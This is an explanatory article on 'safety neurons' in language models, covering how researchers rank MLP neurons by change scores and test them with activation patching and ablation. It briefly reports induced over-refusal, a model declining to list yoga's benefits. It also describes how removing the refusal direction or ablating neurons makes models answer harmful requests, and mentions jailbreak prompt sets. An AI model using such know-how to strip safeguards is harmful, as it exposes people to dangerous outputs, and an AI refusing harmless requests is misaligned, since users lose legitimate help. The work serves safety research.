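# Safety neurons in aligned language models and their role in refusal

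## What is a safety neuron?

A safety neuron is a small unit inside a language model that researchers have linked to safe behaviour, usually the refusal of harmful requests, and have tested by changing its activity and observing what the model writes. Chat assistants decline to help with a poisoning even though the text they learned from contains plenty of information about poisons. They acquired this habit through safety training, which must have changed some of the billions of numbers that make up the model. Much of the research on safety neurons starts from the hope that this change is concentrated in a small part of the network. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, used the name for roughly 5% of the neurons in three mid-sized models, and found that these neurons could restore about 90% of the effect of safety training.

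### Inside a transformer

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), then repeatedly predicts the next token and appends it. Nearly all such models are transformers. For each token, a transformer keeps a running vector called the residual stream (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*). It starts as a fixed vector for the token, and each layer of the model computes something from it and adds the result back in. Because layers only add to the stream, a later layer can cancel what an earlier one added only by adding its negative. After the last layer, the model converts the sum into a probability for every possible next token. In Llama-2-7B, a Meta model often used in this research, the vector has 4,096 entries and the model has 32 layers.

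Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens: an attention head works out how much weight to give each earlier token, then copies a transformed piece of those tokens' residual streams into the current one. This is how the last position of a prompt, where the answer begins, comes to hold information about what the user asked for. The other part is the feed-forward block, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on one position at a time. In the models that Chen and colleagues studied it computes

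MLP(x) = W_down(σ(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x)

Here x is the residual stream at that position, after rescaling. The three W's are matrices of learned weights, ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and σ is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero. W_gate and W_up each turn x into a longer vector, with 11,008 entries in Llama-2-7B, and W_down turns the product of the two back into a vector the size of x.

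An MLP neuron is one entry of that longer vector, read just before W_down. Its value at a given token is its activation. Llama-2-7B has 11,008 × 32 = 352,256 of these neurons. Three lists of weights belong to each: a row of W_gate and a row of W_up, which determine when the neuron is active, and a column of W_down, which is its output vector. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, point out, the block's whole output is then just a weighted sum,

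MLP(x) = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

with aᵢ the activation of neuron i and dᵢ its output vector. The output vector never changes from one prompt to the next. Only the activation does.

For example, a toy neuron in a model whose residual stream has three entries could have a gate row of (1, 1, 0), an up row of (0, 0.5, 1) and an output vector of (0, 0, 0.5). Its σ is the function z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which the Llama models use.

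| Residual stream x | Gate row · x | Up row · x | Activation | Added to the stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 0) | 3 | 1 | 2.86 | (0, 0, 1.43) |
| (3, 0, −1) | 3 | −1 | −2.86 | (0, 0, −1.43) |
| (−4, 0, 1) | −4 | 1 | −0.07 | (0, 0, −0.04) |

On the first input, the neuron pushes the third entry up. On the middle one, the gate is open but the up row gives a negative number, so the neuron pushes the third entry down by the same amount. On the last, it does almost nothing because the gate is shut. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, stress that the same gated neuron can add its output vector in one context and subtract it in another. Knowing that a neuron is strongly active is therefore not enough to determine which of the two it is doing.

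One reason to expect single neurons to be meaningful is that σ acts on each entry separately, which makes the individual entries distinct units in a way that the entries of the residual stream are not. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) also report experimental support in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, where they looked for the parts of Llama-3.1-8B that make a verb agree with its subject. They needed about a hundred times fewer units when they searched among activations read before W_down than among the block's outputs. With a better scoring method, about 200 neurons accounted for the behaviour almost completely.

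A neuron is a defensible unit of study, but it would be a mistake to read each one as a single concept. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) confirms the standard objection to studying neurons, which is that one neuron responds to many unrelated things across its full range of activations. The paper also finds that a neuron at its strongest activations is about as easy to interpret as a feature of a transcoder, a separate network that researchers train to stand in for an MLP block using units that are easier to interpret.

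Researchers were naming neurons after their function before the work on safety. In 2022 Dai and colleagues described "knowledge neurons", whose activity correlates with expressing a particular fact, and Wang and colleagues described "skill neurons", whose activity predicts the right label in a task. Both methods suit tasks where the answer is one of a few tokens. A refusal can take many forms and run for several sentences, so Chen and colleagues built new methods for studying refusals.

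### Two meanings of "neuron"

In *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) define a neuron differently, as any single row or column of any weight matrix in the model, including those in attention. They switch a neuron off by setting its weights to zero. We call this kind of neuron a weight-row neuron.

The two usages are nearly equivalent inside the MLP block, where zeroing a neuron's column of W_down has the same effect as zeroing its activation. This correspondence doesn't hold in attention. A row in one of the matrices that compute attention weights affects which earlier tokens a head attends to, and no MLP neuron does this directly.

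This difference matters when comparing results. Zhao and colleagues found 77% of the safety neurons of Llama-2-7B-Chat in attention. Chen and colleagues found all of theirs in the MLP blocks, but they searched only there. The percentages are not directly comparable either, because Chen and colleagues report a share of MLP neurons (about 5%), while Zhao and colleagues report a share of all parameters (under 1%). Findings about depth or languages that hold for weight-row neurons may well hold for MLP neurons too, but this needs to be tested.

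### Base, SFT and DPO models

Developers make a chat model in stages. Pretraining on a large body of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a harmful question, it might answer or produce more questions like it. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the base model on example conversations, and the resulting SFT model behaves like an assistant. It often learns some caution because the examples include some refusals.

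Preference training comes next. One common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses prompts with two answers each, one marked as better, and makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first trains a separate model to score answers, a step DPO skips. Chen and colleagues trained their SFT models on a public collection of conversations between people and AI assistants, and their DPO models on preferences for harmless answers. This gave them pairs of models that differ by one stage of safety training, and they ranked neurons by a change score, which is how much a neuron's activation differs between the two models. Zhao and colleagues used finished chat models instead.

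Refusals tend to be short and formulaic. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct for an article falsely accusing a US president of heroin addiction. The model replied that it could not create content that defames anyone and offered to help with something else. Phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "As an AI" recur so often that software can find many refusals by searching for them.

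### How researchers measure safety

The simplest measure is the refusal rate, the share of requests that a model refuses. Many studies compute it by searching for stock phrases such as "I'm unable to assist", which can miss refusals worded differently. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) describes an experiment on Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba. With 50 neurons switched off, the model stopped using its usual phrase but still refused, saying instead that what was asked about was illegal and unethical. Only 3 of 520 answers complied, all with disclaimers about legality. A phrase search would have missed many of these refusals and made the neurons seem to control refusal far more than they did.

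Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing, but studies measure it differently. Zhao and colleagues score the output by keywords, so their figure is close to one minus the refusal rate. This method can count an evasive or incoherent answer as a successful attack. In part of their work, Arditi and colleagues use a trained classifier to judge whether the answer does what the harmful request asked.

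*Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) shows how much changes in refusal rates and harmfulness scores can differ. Switching off a small set of MLP activations in four Llama models cut their refusal rates by between 37 and 68 percentage points. But when a second model graded the same kind of output for harmfulness on a fixed rubric, the Llama scores rose by an average of only 6%. It seems that most of the lost refusals were not replaced by seriously harmful answers.

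Chen and colleagues use a cost score, which does not rely on phrases. A model trained on human judgements gives each answer a number, where lower means safer. On one set of harmful questions, the Llama-2-7B base model averaged 2.2, the SFT version −2.4 and the DPO version −11.8. By comparison, a list of pranks to play on a senile person scored about 23. The scores correlate at −0.77 with harmlessness ratings from GPT-4, which is good but not full agreement. A cost score does not record whether the model refused, so a flat refusal and a careful, useful answer can both score well. The researchers also stopped each answer at 128 tokens in these tests, so anything harmful that would have come later was not scored.

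### Correlation and two tests of cause

A neuron that is active on every harmful request and quiet on everything else may help produce the refusal, or it may only respond to a topic such as explosives. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports results that make the second possibility plausible. Its method sorts a model's internal activations into regions, some of which contain only harmful prompts. Of the harmful prompts that the models went on to answer, 75 of 78 in Llama and 32 of 34 in Google's Gemma still fell into those regions. The activations therefore usually distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones even when the models failed to refuse. A neuron chosen because it tracks harm could be part of that distinction without contributing to refusal.

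So researchers intervene in two ways. Activation patching tries to restore the behaviour by copying chosen activations from a run that has it into a run that lacks it. Ablation tries to remove the behaviour by switching off the chosen neurons in a run that has it, usually by setting their activations to zero. If the toy neuron above has an activation of 0.4 in an SFT model and 2.86 in the DPO model on the same text, patching writes 2.86 into the SFT model and ablation writes 0 into the DPO model.

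Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* why these are separate questions. Restoring tests whether the neurons are sufficient for the behaviour, removing tests whether they are necessary, and neither result implies the other. If either of two neurons is enough to trigger a refusal, restoring one brings the refusal back, but removing one changes nothing because the other still works. If the refusal needs both neurons, removing either one prevents it, and restoring only one does nothing.

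Redundancy of this kind exists in real models. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, found six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". Removing any one of them does almost no damage, so someone testing them one at a time would conclude that none of them matters, but removing all six badly disrupts the prediction. Keeping only these six and four neurons that are active nearly everywhere, out of the 86,016 MLP neurons in the same layers, mostly preserves the prediction.

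Each test also has its own bias. Removal tends to understate a neuron's importance because of self-repair, in which other components compensate for the missing one. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case where this backup replaced about 70% of the lost effect. Setting a neuron to zero may also disturb the model in ways that have little to do with refusal, because zero is not a neutral value. Restoring an activation from a late layer also brings in the results of earlier layers, which that activation already reflects. The neurons that restore refusal therefore may not be where the model detects that a request is harmful.

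Chen and colleagues copy activations from DPO models into SFT and base models to restore safe behavior, while Zhao and colleagues remove neurons. The two groups could therefore have found different sets of safety neurons, and both been right, even with the same model and the same definition of a neuron.

### The refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues ran both kinds of test on something larger than a neuron. They averaged the residual stream over many harmful requests, did the same for harmless ones, and subtracted the second average from the first:

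r = mean(x on harmful requests) − mean(x on harmless requests)

The result is a vector, r, whose direction is called the refusal direction. Adding r to the residual stream made models refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma-7B refused to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the residual stream's component along r made models answer harmful requests. This held in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters.

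However, later work found that a single direction does not account for all of refusal in every family of models. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), deleting one direction reduced the refusal rate on harmful requests from 57.5% to zero in the open model OLMo and from 100% to zero in Qwen, but only from 90% to 47.5% in Llama. An MLP neuron can contribute to refusal when its output vector points partly along r, as the toy neuron's would if r lay along the third entry of the stream.

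## How are safety neurons found by comparing a model before and after safety training?

Llama-2-7B has 352,256 MLP neurons. Testing each one separately on 200 harmful questions, the number Chen and colleagues draw from each of their test sets, would mean generating and scoring about 70 million answers. It would also miss neurons that only matter in groups. Researchers therefore first rank the neurons using a selector, a scoring rule that takes little compute, and then intervene only on the top-ranked ones.

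Chen and colleagues rank neurons by how much safety training changed their activity, a method they posted in June 2024. The revised paper, *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, appeared at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2025 and calls the method "inference-time activation contrasting". If safety training works by altering the activity of certain neurons, those neurons should be among the ones that changed most. But a neuron can also change a lot for reasons unrelated to safety, so a high score only makes it a candidate safety neuron.

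### The change score

The method compares two versions of one model, normally an SFT model and the DPO model that continues its training.

1. Give the SFT model a prompt and let it generate an answer, always taking the most probable next token.
2. Run both models over the prompt and this answer. Neither generates anything new at this step.
3. At each token of the answer, record the activation of every MLP neuron in both models.
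4. For each neuron, take the difference between its two activations at every token, square the differences, average them over all the answers and take the square root.
5. Sort the neurons by the result, largest first.

As a formula, the change score of neuron i is

Sᵢ = √( Σₜ (aᵢ(t) − bᵢ(t))² / N )

where aᵢ(t) is the neuron's activation in the SFT model at generated token t, bᵢ(t) is its activation in the DPO model at the same token, and N is the number of generated tokens in all the answers together. Here is the calculation for one neuron and an answer of four tokens:

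| Token | SFT activation | DPO activation | Difference | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

The squares add up to 0.09. Their average is 0.0225, and the square root of that is 0.15.

Squaring keeps opposite changes from cancelling out. This neuron became less active on two tokens and more active on one, so the plain average of its differences is only 0.025. Squaring also gives extra weight to rare, large changes. *SafeSeek* (2026), a later paper on locating safety mechanisms, describes the score of Chen and colleagues differently, as the average absolute difference on harmful instructions. That version gives a similar score of 0.125 for the neuron above, but the two formulas can rank neurons differently. If one neuron changes by 0.10 at all four tokens and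 another changes by 0.30 at a single token, the original formula gives them scores of 0.10 and 0.15, while the *SafeSeek* formula gives 0.10 and 0.075. Anyone who reimplements the method from the later description will get a somewhat different list of neurons.

Both models have to process the same text. If each wrote its own answer, their words would soon differ, and a neuron that merely responds to the word "sorry" would look like a product of safety training. The drawback is that when the SFT model complies with a harmful request, the DPO model's activity is recorded while it processes an unsafe answer it would never give.

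The score has two other limitations. It does not include the neuron's output vector, so it cannot show whether the change pushed the model towards refusing. It is also in raw units of activation, so neurons that were already very active tend to score higher. If a neuron's activations were all ten times those in the table, the same proportional change would give it a score of 1.5, and it would rank far higher even though safety training had not affected it any more strongly.

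### Which text and which models to compare

Chen and colleagues trained the SFT models on about 110,000 conversations from ShareGPT. For the DPO stage, they used HH-RLHF-Harmless, which has about 42,500 training examples. To make this data set, people tried to get harmful replies from a model and marked which of two replies was more harmful. The 200 prompts for selecting neurons came from the same data set and did not overlap with the test questions. With answers of up to 256 tokens, these prompts produced around 40,000 activations per neuron.

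Chen and colleagues also tried other ways of comparing the models. They tested each one by using it to select 20,000 neurons, copying those neurons' activations from the DPO model into the base and SFT models, and measuring how safe the answers became. The table gives the resulting cost scores for Llama-2-7B, averaged here over four sets of harmful requests, with lower scores meaning safer answers. Without copying, the base model averages about 4 and the SFT model about 1.

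| Models compared | Text used for selection | Base model after copying | SFT model after copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT and DPO | SFT model's answers | −6.4 | −9.9 |
| SFT and DPO | DPO model's answers | −6.8 | −9.7 |
| Base and DPO | Base model's answers | −9.1 | −7.9 |
| Base and DPO | DPO model's answers | −7.1 | −8.8 |
| SFT and DPO | Prompts only, all tokens | −3.6 | −6.1 |
| SFT and DPO | Prompts only, last token | 0.1 | −9.5 |

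The top two rows show that it made little difference whether the SFT model or the DPO model wrote the answers, which largely resolves the concern about unfamiliar text.

Earlier studies of neurons typically used activations at the prompt. Here, averaging over all the prompt tokens worked clearly worse than using the whole answer, probably because much of the processing at the prompt serves to interpret the request, while the change in behaviour appears in the answer. Using only the last prompt token worked almost as well as the whole answer for the SFT model, but brought only about 40% of the improvement for the base model. A plausible reason is that the model picks the first word of its reply at this token. In a model that already behaves like an assistant, that word often determines whether a refusal follows. A base model does not follow this pattern and can go wrong at any later point,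 so neurons that matter only at the opening would not be enough.

A simpler explanation for part of the gap is sample size. One token from each of 200 prompts gives 200 activations per neuron, against 40,000 from the answers, so a ranking from the prompts will be noisier. Chen and colleagues conclude that generated tokens give more stable results, which fits the Llama-2 figures. They also report that Gemma-7B behaved unexpectedly in this test and suspect its architecture is the reason.

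Comparing the DPO model with the model that was to receive the activations, on the receiving model's own answers, gave the best results. For the base model, this meant −9.1 instead of −6.4. Chen and colleagues find this intuitive, since the selection then uses the activations that the receiving model has while it generates. But a comparison between the base and DPO models also picks up what the model learned about holding a conversation during supervised fine-tuning, which happens between the two stages. The SFT model is therefore a better starting point for finding what safety training in particular changed, even though the base model benefits less.

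One model in the pair must have been trained from the other. Neurons at the same position in Llama-2 and Mistral-7B are unrelated, so the difference between their activations would be meaningless. This makes the method hard to use on a chat model whose developer has not released an earlier version. Methods that select neurons by comparing harmful with harmless prompts need only the finished model.

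### How much neurons change, and where

Most neurons barely change. In Llama-2-7B, only 876 of 341,248 neurons (about 0.26%) had a change score above 0.1. That total is one layer short of the model's 352,256 neurons. The neuron in the worked example would have been among the 876.

All three models that Chen and colleagues tested in 2024 showed this long tail. Skewness, a measure of how lopsided a distribution is, was 6.99 for Llama-2, 7.20 for Mistral and 19.89 for Gemma. A symmetric distribution has a skewness of 0, and an exponential one has a skewness of 2. Chen and colleagues noticed that the models that ended up safer had longer tails, and they suggest that better alignment may come from more neurons changing substantially. Three models are too few to establish this, and the results don't fit it well. Mistral and Gemma ended up almost equally safe, with cost scores of −13.5 and −13.6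 on one test set, despite very different skewness. Llama-2 had nearly the same skewness as Mistral but ended up less safe, with a score of −11.8.

The researchers took the 20,000 highest-scoring neurons in each model as its safety neurons, because copying that many restored most of the effect of safety training. The score at this cutoff was around 0.035 in all three models. More than 95% of Llama-2's safety neurons scored between 0.035 and 0.1, so the "5%" of neurons in the headline result are mostly ones that changed moderately.

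Chen and colleagues tested the ranking by taking blocks of 20,000 neurons from progressively lower starting points. The benefit of copying fell quickly as the change scores fell, which is good evidence that a neuron's rank is related to its effect on safety. The test doesn't show that the top 20,000 are the best possible set of that size, since a neuron with a modest score could matter more than one with a high score if its output vector points in a direction more relevant to safety.

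In Llama-2 and Mistral, safety neurons appeared in many layers but mostly in the deep ones, near the output. When the researchers split the 20,000 neurons into groups of 5,000 by rank, the lower-ranked groups lay gradually closer to the middle of the network. In Gemma, by contrast, safety neurons were mainly in the first and last layers. The ones that changed most were in shallower layers, while lower-ranked ones were deeper and more evenly spread.

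Chen and colleagues attribute the exception to Gemma's architecture. Gemma has 28 layers instead of 32 and 24,576 MLP neurons per layer, more than twice as many as Llama-2. It also has a different activation function and a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, compared with 32,000 for the other two models. Any of these differences might be responsible, but the researchers did not vary them separately.

Part of the concentration in deep layers could also come from changes carried forward from earlier layers. When training alters a neuron in an early layer, it changes the residual stream that every later layer receives. Later neurons can then have different activations even if training did not alter them directly, and the change score counts both kinds of change. This accumulation does not always put the largest changes in the deepest layers, as Gemma shows, but it is a reason not to assume that the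 layers with the most change are the ones safety training altered directly.

### What the training method builds into the result

Developers usually fine-tune a chat model by adjusting all of its weights, or by adding small trainable matrices to it. Chen and colleagues used a more restrictive method called (IA)³, which leaves the original weights as they are and learns only factors that multiply activations. They applied it only in the MLP blocks, just before W_down, so that the block computes

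MLP(x) = W_down(λ ⊙ σ(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x)

where λ is a list of learned factors, one for each neuron. This is a tiny amount of training. The factors come to 0.005% of the model's parameters, or 352,256 numbers in a model with roughly 6.7 billion. A factor of 1.2 would raise a neuron's activation from 2.86 to 3.43. No factor can give a neuron a new output vector or make it respond to a different kind of input.

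Paper Notes' *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, a summary of the revised paper, explains that (IA)³ preserves the function of each MLP neuron, which is an advantage when comparing neurons before and after safety training. If all the weights could change, a neuron might respond to different things after safety training, or write something else into the residual stream. Its change score would then compare two different neurons in the same position. Copying its activation back into the SFT model would also combine a new activation with an old output vector.

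But the finding that safety training acts through MLP neurons is partly a consequence of this restriction. Safety training could not alter the attention weights, so attention could behave differently only if the MLP blocks fed it different inputs. Any safety the DPO model gained had to start with changes in MLP neuron activations, and the researchers then searched for it among MLP neurons. Zhao and colleagues searched attention too and found most of their safety neurons there. Their result doesn't refute the finding, because they used a different selector and a wider definition of a neuron, but it does show that results can depend heavily on which parts of the model a study searches.

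This objection is weaker against the finding that a small share of the neurons is enough. Copying in a small set of high-scoring neurons restores most of the safety, which is stronger evidence than the skewed change scores. The scores alone would not rule out that training spread the necessary change thinly over all 352,256 neurons, because they are measured in raw units, and even a uniform 10% increase would give the most active neurons the highest scores.

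It is harder to judge how far the results carry over to ordinary training. Training with (IA)³ produced models that were nearly as safe as a commercial one. The DPO version of Llama-2-7B scored −11.8 on a test set where Meta's own chat version scored −13.97. By this measure, rescaling MLP neurons can produce most of the safe behaviour that a developer's full training does, but it is unclear whether Meta's training worked in the same way. Feed-forward neurons do seem to matter in models trained without the (IA)³ restriction, since *Introducing a New Angle on LLM Safety*, from Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, reports some that affect refusal in released chat models.

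Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of full fine-tuning on safety neurons is unknown. They find some reassurance in a 2024 study by Lee and colleagues, in which DPO made the small model GPT-2 less toxic. Many of the weights of toxicity-related neurons hardly changed, and DPO mainly suppressed the neurons' activations, which (IA)³ can also do. However, *Ablation Is Not Enough to Emulate DPO* finds this account incomplete. It measured how far each neuron's change in activation moved the model along a direction associated with toxic text, and found that only 31.8% of the reduction in toxicity came from dampening the toxic neurons. The rest must have come from other changes, which a search limited to the most toxic neurons would miss. The change score is more likely to detect them because it covers every MLP neuron and counts both increases and decreases in activation.

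The training method also affects how many changes unrelated to safety a before-and-after comparison picks up. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) measured how far safety training moved the residual stream at the last token, using 400 instructions, some harmless and some written to get around a model's safeguards. Compared with LoRA, which trains small added matrices, full fine-tuning on refusals caused larger shifts on harmless instructions and smaller shifts on the attacks. DPO caused smaller shifts than fine-tuning on refusals. The paper did not examine (IA)³ or single neurons. If neurons follow the same pattern, though, change scores from a fully fine-tuned model would include more changes unrelated to safety, and the ranking would be less reliable.

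The 2025 revision leaves the question open. It adds a fourth model, Qwen2.5-3B, and keeps the same headline figures. According to Paper Notes, the researchers again trained with (IA)³ in the MLP layers followed by DPO and did not test full fine-tuning.

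## Does copying safety neurons' activations make an unsafe model safe?

A high change score makes a neuron only a candidate safety neuron. To test the candidates, Chen and colleagues copied these neurons' activations from the DPO model into a less safe version of the same model and scored its answers. They first had to extend activation patching, because the usual form measures the effect on only a single predicted token.

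### From one token to a whole answer

Activation patching, also called causal tracing (Zhang and Nanda, 2023, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*), helps researchers locate the parts of a model that matter for a task. The Alignment Forum post *Attribution Patching* describes the ordinary procedure, which uses two prompts that differ in one key detail. A researcher runs the model on one prompt, replaces a single activation with the one from the other prompt's run, and measures how far the output shifts toward the other prompt's answer. The prompts might be "The Colosseum is in the city of" and "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". If copying one activation from the Eiffel Tower run makes "Paris" more probable and "Rome" less so, that activation carries some of the information about the landmark.

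The first token of a reply isn't enough to show whether a model will refuse a harmful request. A reply that starts with "I" could continue as an apology or as advice, and a model can also open with a warning and then give the instructions anyway. Copying activations throughout a longer reply is also difficult, because the recorded activations belong to a fixed text. Once the patched model writes a word that the recorded run doesn't contain, there is no matching activation to copy.

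Chen and colleagues' solution is dynamic activation patching, which records the activations again for every token. It uses one prompt and two models: a donor (the DPO model) and a recipient (the base or SFT model).

1. Run the donor over the request and whatever has been written of the answer, and record the activations of the chosen neurons.
2. Run the recipient over the same text, overwriting those neurons' activations with the recorded ones. All its other neurons compute their activations as usual.
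3. Take the recipient's most probable next token and add it to the text.
4. Repeat with the longer text until the answer ends.

Suppose the request is for help stealing an ambulance, and the first round produces "I". Both models then process the request plus "I", and the recipient picks the next word using newly copied activations. The donor never picks words, but it processes every word the recipient has written. If the recipient starts to comply, the copied activations therefore come from a safety-trained model that is processing a partly written harmful answer. This gives the recipient a chance to change course mid-answer, which activations recorded in advance could not do.

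Copying activations requires one pass through each model for every token generated. Testing one set of neurons in one recipient model on 800 questions, with answers of up to 128 tokens, can take about 205,000 passes. All the experiments in the 2024 paper took about 1,000 hours of computing on A100 graphics processors.

### How much safer the answers became

Chen and colleagues copied the activations of the 20,000 neurons with the highest change scores. These made up 5.7% of the MLP neurons in Llama-2-7B, 4.4% in Mistral-7B and 2.9% in Gemma-7B. They measured the effect on four collections of requests, all separate from the prompts used to rank the neurons. BeaverTails supplied harmful questions, and RedTeam supplied prompts that people wrote to provoke harmful replies. HarmBench is a list of 400 harmful behaviours in seven subject areas. JailBreakLLMs contains 390 prompts, gathered from four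 online platforms over six months, that people devised to get around safeguards.

These are the cost scores for Llama-2-7B after copying:

| Recipient | BeaverTails | RedTeam | HarmBench | JailBreakLLMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | −7.2 | −5.5 | −4.7 | −8.3 |
| SFT model | −12.0 | −12.2 | −8.0 | −7.6 |

On this scale, a polite refusal to help steal the ambulance scored −19.6, and the list of pranks mentioned earlier scored about 23. Every average in the table is on the safe side, below zero, including those of the base model, which had no safety training.

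The paper's headline is that copying these neurons restores over 90% of the safety performance. One can check this by working out how much of the gap between recipient and donor the copying closed:

share closed = (score before − score after) / (score before − donor's score)

On BeaverTails, copying the activations lowered the Llama-2 SFT model's score from −2.4 to −12.0, slightly below the DPO model's −11.8, which closed 102% of the gap between them. On HarmBench, it lowered the SFT model's score from 5.0 to −8.0, which closed 81% of the gap to the DPO model's −11.0. The base model's score on BeaverTails fell from 2.2 to −7.2, which closed 67% of the gap to the DPO model.

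The 2025 revision of the paper reports these shares directly and calls them causal effects. The percentages below come from Paper Notes, except the averages, which are calculated from them. The last column shows the change in a general-ability score.

| Recipient | BeaverTails | RedTeam | HarmBench | JailBreakLLMs | Average | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 base | 56 | 65 | 63 | 78 | 66 | −0.01 |
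| Llama-2 SFT | 101 | 101 | 76 | 73 | 88 | +0.01 |
| Mistral base | 71 | 63 | 134 | 103 | 93 | −0.04 |
| Mistral SFT | 90 | 80 | 74 | 75 | 80 | +0.01 |
| Gemma SFT | 96 | 84 | 79 | 89 | 87 | −0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 SFT | 83 | 81 | 68 | 83 | 79 | +0.01 |

Only 5 of the 24 percentages are above 90. The headline claim of more than 90% holds for the four SFT models on BeaverTails, where they average 92.5%. They average 86.5% on RedTeam, 80% on JailBreakLLMs and 74% on HarmBench. "About 80%" would be a fairer summary for models that already behave like assistants. That is still a large effect for a few percent of the MLP neurons, and it extends to kinds of request that were not used to choose them.

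The two worst figures from the 2024 scores drop further in the revision, from 81% to 76% for the SFT model on HarmBench and from 67% to 56% for the base model on BeaverTails. The base model probably falls short partly because the neurons were ranked by comparing the SFT and DPO models. With the alternative ranking described earlier, which compares the base and DPO models on the base model's own answers, the patched base model reached −10.4 on BeaverTails, closing 90% of the gap based on the 2024 scores.

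Chen and colleagues trained five pairs of SFT and DPO models with different random seeds and repeated the copying on each pair. The seed made very little difference, so chance in the training runs doesn't explain the results.

### Harmless answers and refusals

The formula allows shares above 100%. Llama-2's 101% on BeaverTails exceeds that mark by too little to need explaining, but Mistral's 134% on HarmBench means the base model with copied activations scored as clearly safer than the DPO model that supplied them. It seems unlikely that the base model had become better at refusing than the DPO model. A base model often fails to do what a prompt asks, and a rambling or irrelevant continuation can count as harmless.

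The Llama-2 cost scores are weak evidence of the same thing. After copying, the SFT model is safer than the base model on three of the collections, but the base model is slightly safer on JailBreakLLMs (−8.3 against −7.6). Many jailbreak prompts depend on the model following elaborate instructions, such as playing a character without rules. A model that follows instructions badly is partly protected from these prompts for reasons unrelated to safety neurons. Counting refusals alongside the cost scores would help distinguish these explanations.

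The percentage of the gap closed also differs from the percentage of requests answered safely, because the cost score is an average, and very different sets of answers can have the same average. If every answer on HarmBench were either as safe as the ambulance refusal or as harmful as the list of pranks, the Llama-2 SFT model's averages would correspond to 57% harmful answers before copying and 27% after, compared with 20% for the DPO model. Copying would have closed 81% of the gap, and more than a quarter of the answers would still be harmful. Real answers don't fall into two such groups, so these percentages aren't estimates of how often the models complied. But a model that closes 81% of the gap could still be unsafe.

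There is reasonably good evidence that copying the activations leaves a model's other abilities intact. In 2024 Chen and colleagues measured perplexity, which is how poorly a model predicts a text, on the full test set of Wikitext-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The revised paper uses several general benchmarks, and no score moved by more than 0.05. But perplexity on Wikipedia articles would miss one likely side effect, the refusal of harmless questions, because a patched model that had begun to refuse them could still predict the articles well.

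### Would other neurons do as well?

Overwriting 20,000 activations at every token is such a large change that it might make a model safer whichever neurons were involved. Chen and colleagues therefore also copied the activations of 20,000 random neurons, with the same number from each layer as in the safety set. Matching by layer matters because deeper neurons are closer to the output and might have more influence for that reason alone. Copying the random neurons' activations had a much weaker effect. Paper Notes gives p-values between about 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹⁸ for the difference, so it is almost certainly not due to chance, though p-values don't measure its size.

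The equally large blocks of lower-ranked neurons described earlier serve as another control, and they too did less for safety.

Both controls, the random set and the low-ranked block, are weak because they consist largely of neurons that barely changed during safety training. If a neuron has an activation of 0.30 in the SFT model and 0.31 in the DPO model, overwriting one value with the other does almost nothing. The controls were therefore bound to do less than the safety set, which contains the neurons with the biggest differences. They rule out the idea that overwriting any 20,000 neurons makes a model safer, but they don't show whether the copied values matter, or whether disturbing the safety neurons by a similar amount in some other way would also produce harmless answers.

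A stricter control would use the same neurons but change the values, for example by shuffling each neuron's changes among the tokens. Chen and colleagues came close to this when they copied activations from a model trained for helpfulness into the safety-trained model, which made the safety-trained model less safe. So the values matter, at least for the neurons that the two kinds of training share.

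The revision also compares its neurons with those chosen by two other methods, one from research on pruning (removing weights from a model) and one from Zhao and colleagues. Copying the activations of the neurons chosen by these other methods typically closed between −10% and 30% of the gap, where a negative figure means that the answers became less safe. This supports using the change score to find neurons that can restore safety. It is weaker evidence against the other methods, because both look for parts whose removal does damage, and those parts may not be able to restore safety by themselves.

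*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) shows what a stricter test of individual neurons can look like. It studies ten vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, and starts from about a million candidate neurons. A simple classifier first narrows these down to about a thousand. The method then replaces each remaining neuron's activation with its average over a set of safe requests, and measures the effect on harmful request q as

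ΔP = P(refuse q, unpatched) − P(refuse q, patched)

The paper applies the same procedure to 300 control neurons from outside the candidate pool, distributed across layers in the same proportions as the candidates. A neuron passes only if its average effect is positive, agrees in sign with the classifier, and differs significantly from the controls' effects after correcting for the number of neurons tested. This design measures refusal directly and tests each neuron individually. But it removes safe behaviour instead of restoring it, so its results cannot confirm or refute Chen and colleagues' percentages.

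### What the donor model contributes

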